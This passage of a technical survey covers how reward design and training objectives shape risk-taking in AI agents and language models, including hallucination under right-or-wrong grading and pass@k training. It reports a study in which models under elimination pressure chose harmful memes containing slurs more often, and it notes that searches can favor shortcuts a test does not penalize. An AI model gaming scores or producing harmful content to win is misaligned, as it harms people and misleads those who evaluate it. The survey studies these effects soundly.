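These experiments support the mechanism in the example with the loss of 20, but none of them included an action with rare, very large losses, so that result is still only a calculation. The calculation also covers a single training step, and the effect would change as the risky action became more or less common in the group.

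Subtracting the mean can also cause problems when a response's reward depends on the others in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) examines rewards for giving varied answers. If two responses each earn a bonus for differing from the other, subtracting the mean cancels the bonus. GRPO favors responses that score above the others in their group, even if they do so by lowering the others' rewards. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters was trained to match the range of human opinion on survey questions. With groups of two, GRPO made the model favor the majority answer and raised its error from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method reduced the error to 0.08. Competition within the group made these answers less varied, whereas dividing by the standard deviation had made forecasts riskier.

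### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

An agent's losses can have a limit even if no programmer clips them. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when they run out of resources. An agent with a budget of $b$ can't lose more than $b$, so an outcome worth $R$ changes its budget by

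$$\max(-b, R).$$

This limit encourages gambling, much as it does for the owner of a company that runs on borrowed money. But going broke also ends the agent's chance to earn more, which encourages caution. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest expected reward. An agent with a small budget tends to gamble when little time is left and to play it safe when there is plenty.

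In one of their examples, an agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each of three rounds. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its expected value is zero. Always choosing silver leaves the agent with $4. Its best plan starts with gold and leaves it with $6.88 on average. The agent goes broke in the first round half the time, but it then loses only its $1 instead of $10.

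If the agent's employer pays the losses beyond the agent's budget, the same plan leaves the two of them with a combined average of only $1.25, compared with $4 from silver. With ten rounds, the agent does better to start with silver, because going broke early would make it miss many later payments. The employer can therefore reduce the gambling by making the agent plan further ahead.

A larger penalty for the worst outcome may not help. In another example, an AI assistant's user has 10 points of satisfaction left and will end the conversation if they run out. A moderate answer gains 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise, an average of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise, an average of 4.5. If the assistant has only one answer left to give, it can lose no more than the user's remaining 10 points, so it values the moderate answer at 8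 and the detailed one at 9, and gives the detailed one. Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 would not change its choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer must instead raise the reward for outcomes that the risky action can't produce, which isn't always possible.

They calculated these policies for agents that know all the odds and did not train any agents. They also gave the coin game to five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All five chose silver when there were ten rounds. With three rounds, the two models without extended reasoning still chose silver. The three reasoning models chose silver when told to answer quickly, but gold when told to think as long as they needed.

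These answers match the theory, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues say the test was not meant to be statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the expected answer for ten rounds despite an arithmetic error. The instructions also told the models to maximize expected returns and explained that the game would stop if they ran out of money. The test therefore suggests that a model can work out when limited losses make gambling worthwhile, but not that training under such limits would teach it to gamble.

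## Language models graded right or wrong

Most tests that ask language models factual questions give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." This is a threshold reward, so a model that doesn't know the answer can earn the point only by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading helps explain why models still produce *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

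### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

Guessing remains an advantage on a longer test. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses, with 30% of its guesses correct. The guesser gets about 12 more right and 28 wrong, so it scores about 72, compared with 60 for the model that abstains.

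Whether the guess lowers the user's expected value depends on how much an error harms the user. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to the user. The grade for a wrong answer is zero despite the harm, much as a hedge fund's performance fee is zero in a losing year.

This grading can affect models because developers compare them on these tests and often train them on a similar reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

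Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular or influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, for example, scores an admission of uncertainty about a software bug the same as a failed repair. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, but a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so WildBench may reward guessing too.

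### How large the penalty should be

A penalty for errors can make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs $k$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)k,$$

which is positive only if $p > k/(1+k)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the evaluator sets $k/(1+k)$ equal to $t$, which gives

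$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

With this penalty, the expected score for answering is $(p-t)/(1-t)$. It is negative below $t$, zero at $t$ and positive above it:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
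| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the 100-question example scores 44 and the careful model still scores 60.

Some school exams have long used such penalties. The SAT, a US college admission test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question, which made a blind guess worth zero on average.

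Kalai and colleagues want each test to state its penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, because whether a model should answer when it is 60% confident depends on that penalty. They also want the penalties in mainstream tests. A separate hallucination test would do little if developers still cared most about tests that reward guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the argument published in *Nature*, calls tests with a stated penalty "open-rubric" evaluations. Its experiment gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions, with varying instructions about when to abstain, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the paper's code. The experiment tests how finished models respond to instructions, not whether different grading would lead developers to train them differently.

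### Training a model to report its confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward instead. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, the reward is

$$a - (q-a)^2.$$

The second term is the quadratic scoring rule that meteorologists use, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right, $p$. That expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. At a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while reporting 90% gives −0.27.

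Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the logarithmic rule, an honest answer at 30% confidence would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The confidence gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

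| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Confidence gap | Accuracy elsewhere | Confidence gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced a gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy, the same gap that a model with 63% accuracy would have if it always reported 100% confidence. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Adding confidence to the reward almost closed the gap on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy, and reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics problems.

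The comparison somewhat favors the new reward, because the researchers asked the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward for its confidence only during testing. Training a second model to estimate confidence gave most of the same improvement on HotpotQA but requires running two large models.

The new reward also doesn't teach the model to abstain. Since $p^2$ is never negative, even an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns a small reward on average if the model reports 5% confidence. The user or developer still has to decide which answers are too uncertain to use.

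### What current models score

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. Its main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones and counts abstentions as zero. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. At launch, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's did so mainly because they got more answers right.

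By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its score implies that it got about 24% wrong and that about 9% were abstentions and partial answers. It was right on about 74% of the questions it answered. A model that answered only when it was more than 50% confident could have a similar record, so these errors don't prove reckless guessing.

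The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The website Live in the Future reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model was therefore wrong on 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions, which gives an index of 20. A model with the same accuracy but Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate of 36% would have an index of about 42.

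Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the lowest rate so far among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. By the same definition, such a model is wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions. Whether that is better than a bolder model depends on the penalty. The table compares Claude Fable 5.1's record with that of a cautious model that gets 45% right and 2.3% wrong, assuming that neither changes its answers when the penalty changes:

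| Record | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67% right, 24% wrong | 67 | 43 | −5 |
| 45% right, 2.3% wrong | 45 | 43 | 38 |

At least one prominent ranking now counts errors against a model. In version 4.0 of its overall index, Artificial Analysis replaced three tests with AA-Omniscience and a test of office work, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. One of the three, MMLU-Pro, was among the nine tests in the 2025 survey that gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis also made the change because leading models were scoring close to the maximum on the older tests.

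### Other causes of false answers

Language models hallucinate before anyone grades their answers, so right-or-wrong grading can't explain where hallucinations begin. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate after this stage is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge the validity of statements in a test where half are valid and half are random errors. If a person's birthday never appeared in the text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It would misjudge about half of such statements in the test, so nearly all the birthdays it produces for such people will be wrong.

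The share of facts that appear only once in the training text is an estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the model's probabilities match the text well. Errors in the text would cause the model to make more mistakes.

Some false answers come from weak reasoning rather than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts, while a reasoning model from the same company counted letters reliably by spelling out the word. A penalty for errors would help with such mistakes only if the model could detect that its count was doubtful.

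Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes another cause, which Anthropic found in one of its models. A circuit that produces "I don't know" was active by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. That signal could misfire when the model recognized a name but didn't know the fact in question. Naru News also points to training on human preferences, which may favor definite answers.

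These causes are compatible with the argument about grading, which is mainly about why later training doesn't remove the errors. The evidence for that argument is mostly indirect. In a chart published by OpenAI, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward, but that training also involved human preferences. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the right-or-wrong reward widened the confidence gap on unfamiliar datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. That is more direct evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether the model would guess when it could abstain.

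### Models that abstain too much

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. But a model that always abstains is useless, so a low hallucination rate is little evidence that a model is useful unless it also answers many questions correctly. In September 2026, for example, the model with the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

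A high penalty can also discourage useful answers. At a penalty of 9, a model should withhold an answer that is 80% likely to be right. That may suit a question about a drug dose, but someone trying to remember the name of a film would rather have the guess. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm from an error, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the task and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary penalties as long as the instructions state them.

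Penalties also rely on the model's ability to judge its own accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in answers that are right only 40% of the time, it will answer despite a penalty of 3 points and lose 1.4 points per question on average. The penalty gives the model's developer a reason to correct the overconfidence, but doesn't prevent the false answers in the meantime.

### Whether a visible rank adds risk

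A leaderboard can weaken the effect of an error penalty. Suppose a model is five points behind the leader, has 40 questions left and is 45% confident in each answer. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, answering them all lowers the model's expected score by four points but gives it about an 8% chance of overtaking the leader. It has no chance if it abstains, so guessing is the better strategy when only first place matters.

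Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, studied models in a simulated market that offered a similar gamble. In each round, a model chose a meme about a news event and an online community in which to post it, and earned points called karma. If $b$ is a meme's base popularity, a funny meme posted in the right community earned $6b$. A harmful one, such as a meme with a slur, earned $6b$ with a probability of 70%, but moderators removed it otherwise and the model lost $4b$. The harmful meme's expected value was therefore

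$$0.7 \times 6b - 0.3 \times 4b = 3b.$$

Harmful memes were slightly more popular on average, but in all 98 events the best harmful meme had a lower expected value than the best funny one (an average of 2,854 karma versus 5,425). The models were told that there was a 30% chance of removal and that removal carried a penalty, but not the exact payoffs.

In the single-player version, when the instructions described a struggle to survive, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. These instructions combined a higher target, a threat of elimination, a history of losses and harsher language. Sakib and colleagues then varied the main elements separately with three of the models. Adding a rule that eliminated models with too little karma raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, an increase of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to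 17.3). A higher target, threatening language and an instruction to maximize karma aggressively each had no clear effect.

The elimination rule resembles a threshold reward, but it didn't justify the gamble. In a sample prompt, the model needed 1,365 karma per round to reach its target, and the best funny meme in the right community earned about four times as much with no risk of removal. The models probably overestimated how much karma harmful memes would earn, just as the Stavanger students overestimated the value of betting. Raising the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50% didn't reduce the harmful choices.

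In the tournament, ten models played at the same time and saw a live leaderboard. Models in the top half chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time, and those in the bottom half 37.8%, so trailing models didn't noticeably take more risk. But this comparison mixes the effect of rank with differences between models, since the three models that chose harmful memes least often also finished in the top three. A better test would compare the same model's choices when it was ahead and when it was behind, as Genakos and Pagliero did for weightlifters.

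The models also chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. This difference could arise even if no model ever changed its behavior, because models that often choose harmful memes also have more removals. It therefore doesn't show that the models were gambling to recover a loss.

The tournament differed from the single-player version in more than its leaderboard, so comparing the two can't isolate the leaderboard's effect. Models that posted in the same community each earned 30% less, and those that posted the same meme earned 15% less. The instructions also required each model to reason about its competitors' strategies.

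In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade an asset for 30 periods. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and the experimenters bought it back for 14 at the end. Cash earned 5% interest per period, so a share was worth its average dividend of 0.7 divided by 0.05, or 14, throughout. A trader who paid 20 would earn an average of only 3.5% per period in dividends and lose 6 at the end, unless they first sold the share at a high price.

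Henning and colleagues varied which of six models did the trading, and whether a market contained 20 copies of one model or four copies of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept prices close to 14, while GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced bubbles. Prices also stayed near 14 in two of the three mixed markets, but the third had a bubble. Henning and colleagues told every trader to maximize its own profit, not to finish ahead of the others, although they call the mixed markets a "battle royale".

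Neither experiment varies rank alone. Researchers could do this by adapting the design that Kirchler and colleagues used with finance professionals. Every model would get the same choices and goal, but only half would receive a ranking.

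## Training for the best of several attempts

Reward clipping and division by a group's spread can change an agent's attitude to risk by accident. Some programmers change it deliberately, usually because they will run the agent several times and keep only the best result.

Suppose one method of solving a problem always scores 0.6, while another scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The gamble has half the expected score. But over $k$ independent attempts, it scores 1 at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^k$, so the expected best score is:

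| Attempts | Sure method | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.657 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.942 |

Researchers call the expected best score among $k$ attempts *max@k*. When each attempt is either right or wrong, this is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one attempt is right.

With three or more attempts, the gamble is the better choice, provided that a reliable picker selects the best attempt and failures do little harm. If the picker chooses at random whenever it doesn't find the best attempt, it has to find the best one 84% of the time with three attempts, or 47% with eight, for the gamble to match the sure method. If the picker is perfect but each failed attempt subtracts 0.1, the average of 5.6 failures in eight attempts lowers the gamble's value from 0.94 to 0.38.

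### One number that sets the attitude to risk

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, trace one of the oldest objectives of this kind to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. Instead of the expected reward, the agent maximizes the *entropic objective*,

$$J_b = \frac{1}{b}\log E\left[e^{bR}\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ sets the attitude to risk. When $b$ is positive, the exponential magnifies large rewards more than small ones. The logarithm and the division by $b$ then return the result to the original scale, so a certain 0.6 is worth 0.6 at any $b$. The value of the gamble depends on $b$:

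| $b$ | Value of the gamble |
| --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.15 |
| Close to 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 2.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.85 |

An agent with a negative $b$ avoids risk, one with $b$ close to zero is risk-neutral, and one with a positive $b$ seeks risk. In this example, the agent switches to the gamble when $b$ rises above about 2.6. At extreme values of $b$, only the best possible reward matters if $b$ is positive, or the worst if it is negative.

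If rewards are normally distributed, the objective equals the mean reward plus $b/2$ times the variance. At $b = 0.5$, an agent would give up one unit of expected reward to raise the reward's standard deviation from 0 to 2, while at $b = -0.5$ it would give up one unit to prevent that increase.

The way an agent learns can also make it risk-seeking or risk-averse. Many programs estimate the value of an action by moving the estimate a little toward each new result. If results above and below the estimate count equally, the estimate settles at the average. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) applies a function to the difference between each result and the estimate before updating the estimate. A convex function makes the agent risk-seeking, and a concave one makes it risk-averse.

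The simplest such rule, which Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, gives good and bad surprises different fixed weights. If good surprises count three times as much as bad ones, the estimate for the gamble settles at 0.56 instead of 0.3. Above a ratio of 3.5, the agent prefers the gamble to the certain 0.6. Delétang and colleagues use a smooth version of this rule. Its estimate matches the entropic objective exactly if the results are normally distributed and approximately otherwise.

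### Why more attempts favor variety

On a single right-or-wrong question, training for pass@k never conflicts with training for one attempt, because both scores rise with the model's chance $p$ of answering correctly. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that a conflict can arise only because the same model answers many questions.

For example, suppose method A solves 60% of a set of questions, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which method a question needs. If it always uses A, it solves 60% of the questions however many attempts it gets. If it chooses between A and B at random on each attempt, it solves only 50% with one attempt but 99.6% with eight. Choosing at random lowers expected single-attempt accuracy by ten points, but a user who can check eight answers is much better off.

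Training for pass@k changes how much each question counts. Compared with ordinary training, it multiplies a question's influence by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With eight attempts, a question the model answers correctly 5% of the time counts 5.6 times as much as usual, while one it answers correctly half the time counts only 0.06 times as much as usual. The model will almost certainly solve the second question within eight attempts, so further training on it adds little to pass@8.

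### Giving credit to the attempt that made the difference

The most direct way to train for max@k is to give each of $k$ attempts the best score in the group. An attempt that scored 0 then gets as much credit as the one that scored 1, a problem that *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls "hitchhiking". The undeserved credit averages out over many groups, so the method still optimizes for max@k, but it learns slowly.

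RSPO, short for Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization, credits each attempt only with what it added. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, use what amounts to the same rule in their experiments:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question, and a program scores each one.
2. For every possible team of $k$ attempts, the method works out how much each member raised the team's best score.
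3. It adds up these gains for each attempt and divides by the number of teams.
4. Training makes each attempt more likely in proportion to the result.

With 16 attempts and teams of eight there are 12,870 possible teams, but both papers derive formulas that avoid listing them. For four attempts that scored 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the credits are:

| Score | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
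| 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $k=1$, each attempt's credit is proportional to its own score, as in ordinary training. At $k=4$, only the best attempt gets any credit.

Walder and Karkhanis, who work at Google DeepMind, trained two language models with 16 attempts per question. The table compares models trained for a single attempt with models trained for the best of eight, on questions outside the training set:

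| Model and subject | One attempt: trained for 1 → for 8 | Sixteen attempts: trained for 1 → for 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% → 20.7% | 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2% → 48.6% | 56.8% → 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7% → 35.8% | 61.0% → 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4% → 63.6% | 72.8% → 79.3% |

The models trained for eight attempts scored 1.6 to 3.8 points lower on a single attempt and 5 to 11 points higher with sixteen. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the single-attempt losses are about two to four standard errors. But all four single-attempt scores fell, as they should if the models gave up expected score for variety.

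This trade-off may be avoidable. In one run, Walder and Karkhanis trained a model for the best of eight attempts for the first 1,500 steps and for a single attempt after that. Compared with a model trained for a single attempt throughout, the final model did better when given several attempts and no worse when given one.

On hard tasks, training for the best of several attempts can even improve the first attempt. Ordinary training of Gemma 2 9B stalled on puzzles from the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. The model found a correct solution at least once for only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% when it trained for the best of eight attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy on new puzzles was 2% with ordinary training and 27% with best-of-eight training. If a model never solves a puzzle, it has no success to learn from, so more varied attempts early in training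 can raise its expected score later.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on five sets of problems. RSPO did better than giving every attempt in a team the team's best score, and the gap grew as the team size rose from two to eight, as the hitchhiking explanation predicts. Since both methods optimize the same objective, this is evidence that assigning credit more precisely helps, not that risk-seeking does. Models also tended to do best when the number of attempts in the test matched the number in training.

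### Risk-seeking as a way to explore

A pretrained language model strongly prefers certain kinds of answer, and ordinary training may only strengthen that preference. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses among 100 options, each with a fixed reward. The best option has a reward of 1, but the agent starts with a strong preference for another with a reward of 0.6. A risk-neutral agent stayed with the 0.6 option. Agents trained on the entropic objective with $b$ of at least 4 found the best one.

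The only randomness in this test comes from the agent's own choices. Once the agent has found the best option, it can choose it every time, so it ends with a higher expected reward and no variation in reward. Here the agent seeks risk in order to learn, rather than because it prefers uncertain results. But Jiang and colleagues prove that increasing $b$ beyond some point slows the improvement.

Their method for language models, RS-GRPO, replaces the usual advantage of a response with reward $r_i$ by

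$$A_i = \frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{e^{br_i}}{\operatorname{mean}(e^{br})} - 1\right),$$

where the mean is over all responses to the same question. If the model gets a question right once in 16 attempts, setting $b$ to 2 makes every advantage about 2.3 times as large as in risk-neutral training. If it gets the question right 15 times, every advantage shrinks by about half. With right-or-wrong rewards, the method therefore shifts training toward hard questions, much as pass@k does, but it never ignores the easier ones completely.

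The next table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The comparison is with GRPO, the group-based method that many developers use:

| Model | One attempt: GRPO → RS-GRPO | 32 attempts: GRPO → RS-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% → 21.3% | 37.5% → 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% → 28.6% | 45.3% → 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% → 30.3% | 48.1% → 53.1% |

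These models did better with 32 attempts and lost little or nothing with one. In an analysis of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8% of questions went from never right under GRPO to sometimes right with this method, while 3% went the other way. But the method did worse than GRPO on easy questions, as 3% of all questions went from always right to occasionally wrong and only 1% did the reverse. With very many attempts, two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did better than with GRPO but no better than before any of this training.

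Jiang and colleagues also tried Walder and Karkhanis's method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It scored 16.7% with one attempt and 36.6% with 32, worse than GRPO. They attribute this to the method never assigning negative credit, which they say made the model's answers lose variety quickly. Zhang and colleagues consider the lack of negative credit an advantage because it makes training more stable. Each group got good results with its own setup, so the success of these methods probably depends on other details of training.

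### When the first answer has to be right

Many users get only one answer, because more attempts would take too long or cost too much, or because nothing can reliably check them. To measure what such users lose, Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for the best of eight attempts and tested it on 500 new mathematics problems:

| Training steps | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in eight |
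| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% |

After 500 steps, the model's score had fallen by 2.40 points with one attempt and risen by 1.65 with eight. Suppose some users get one answer and the rest can check eight. The trained model would solve more problems overall only if at least 59% of its uses came from users who can check eight.

Barakat and colleagues attribute the loss to *prompt interference*, where a change to the model that helps with one question can hurt it on another. Training for pass@8 gives extra weight to questions the model rarely solves, and improving on those can lower its single-attempt accuracy by making it worse at questions it usually solves. The directions of change that would most improve pass@1 and pass@8 went from nearly unrelated to clearly opposed during training, which supports this explanation.

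The five training runs gave consistent results, so the loss in single-attempt accuracy is unlikely to be chance. But the loss is measured against the model before training. Ordinary training on the same questions might also have changed this accuracy, so the experiment doesn't measure exactly how much of the loss came from choosing pass@8.

### Searching for one discovery

In a search for a new mathematical construction or a faster program, a single success can be enough. In 2021, Petersen and colleagues used a "risk-seeking policy gradient" to find formulas that fit a dataset. Their program learned only from its highest-scoring attempts, such as the top 5%, because only the best formula mattered.

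*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a large language model, gpt-oss-120b. The model keeps training while it works on one problem, making 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, which costs about $500. Many attempts build on earlier solutions, and the search favors earlier solutions that led to a high best score rather than a high average score.

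The training uses the entropic objective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no constant $b$ that worked well across tasks. A large $b$ made early training unstable, while a small one gave too weak a signal later, when improvements were tiny. So they adjust $b$ for each starting point to keep any single update from changing the model too much.

The table compares the results with the best known when they published in January 2026, and with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without further training:

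| Problem | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 | With training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Running time of a graphics-chip program, in microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

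The method set records on three of these four problems. The comparison with 25,600 attempts without training shows that repeated sampling alone was not enough for most of them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entropic objective, though, because the trained model could also build on its earlier solutions.

Selection in these searches is unusually reliable because anyone can check a mathematical construction by calculation, and failures have little consequence. *CURIO* (2026) describes seven discovery tasks in which a program scores every candidate and gives 0 to any that breaks the rules. Each candidate gets at most about 18 minutes of computing time. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) also uses the entropic objective, but trains only a small model that suggests changes, while a second model, which doesn't learn, carries them out.

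Even here, the score may miss something important. The organizers of the graphics-chip contest confirmed that the winning program met their rules, but warned that its less precise numbers could cause errors in full-scale use. A search that keeps the fastest of thousands of programs will also favor any shortcut that the test doesn't penalize.

### What caution costs

If there is only one attempt and a failure would be serious, a designer may want risk aversion instead. A common choice of objective is *conditional value at risk*, the average outcome in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) defines it for losses, but it works the same way for rewards. Petersen's objective does the opposite and averages the best cases.

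This measure can make an agent turn down very good gambles. Suppose an action earns 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Its average over the worst 10% of cases is zero, so an agent that counts only those cases would prefer a guaranteed reward of 1, even though the gamble earns 90 on average. If the agent counted the worst 20% instead, it would value the gamble at 50 and take it.

Cen and colleagues object that designers usually have no principled reason for the risk measure they choose. They prefer to compare two options at every possible share, which is equivalent to a test called second-order stochastic dominance. In this example, as is common, neither option wins at every share. Their method therefore measures how far one option is from beating another and looks for a choice that no alternative clearly beats.

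Delétang and colleagues tested both caution and risk-seeking in a simple simulated world. An agent had 25 steps to reach a reward of 1 and lost 1 point for each step in water. Half the time, wind pushed it in a random direction. They trained five agents, with $b$ from −0.8 to 0.8.

The risk-seeking agents took the shortest route, right beside the water, and the risk-averse ones took the longest. Agents with a higher $b$ spent more time in the water. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average reward. The most risk-averse agent spent the least time in the water but sometimes failed to reach the goal, so its average reward was slightly lower.

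A designer might accept that loss to protect a robot that water could ruin. But if the 1-point penalty reflects the full harm of a wet step, the risk-neutral agent already accounts for it, and extra caution only lowers the expected reward.
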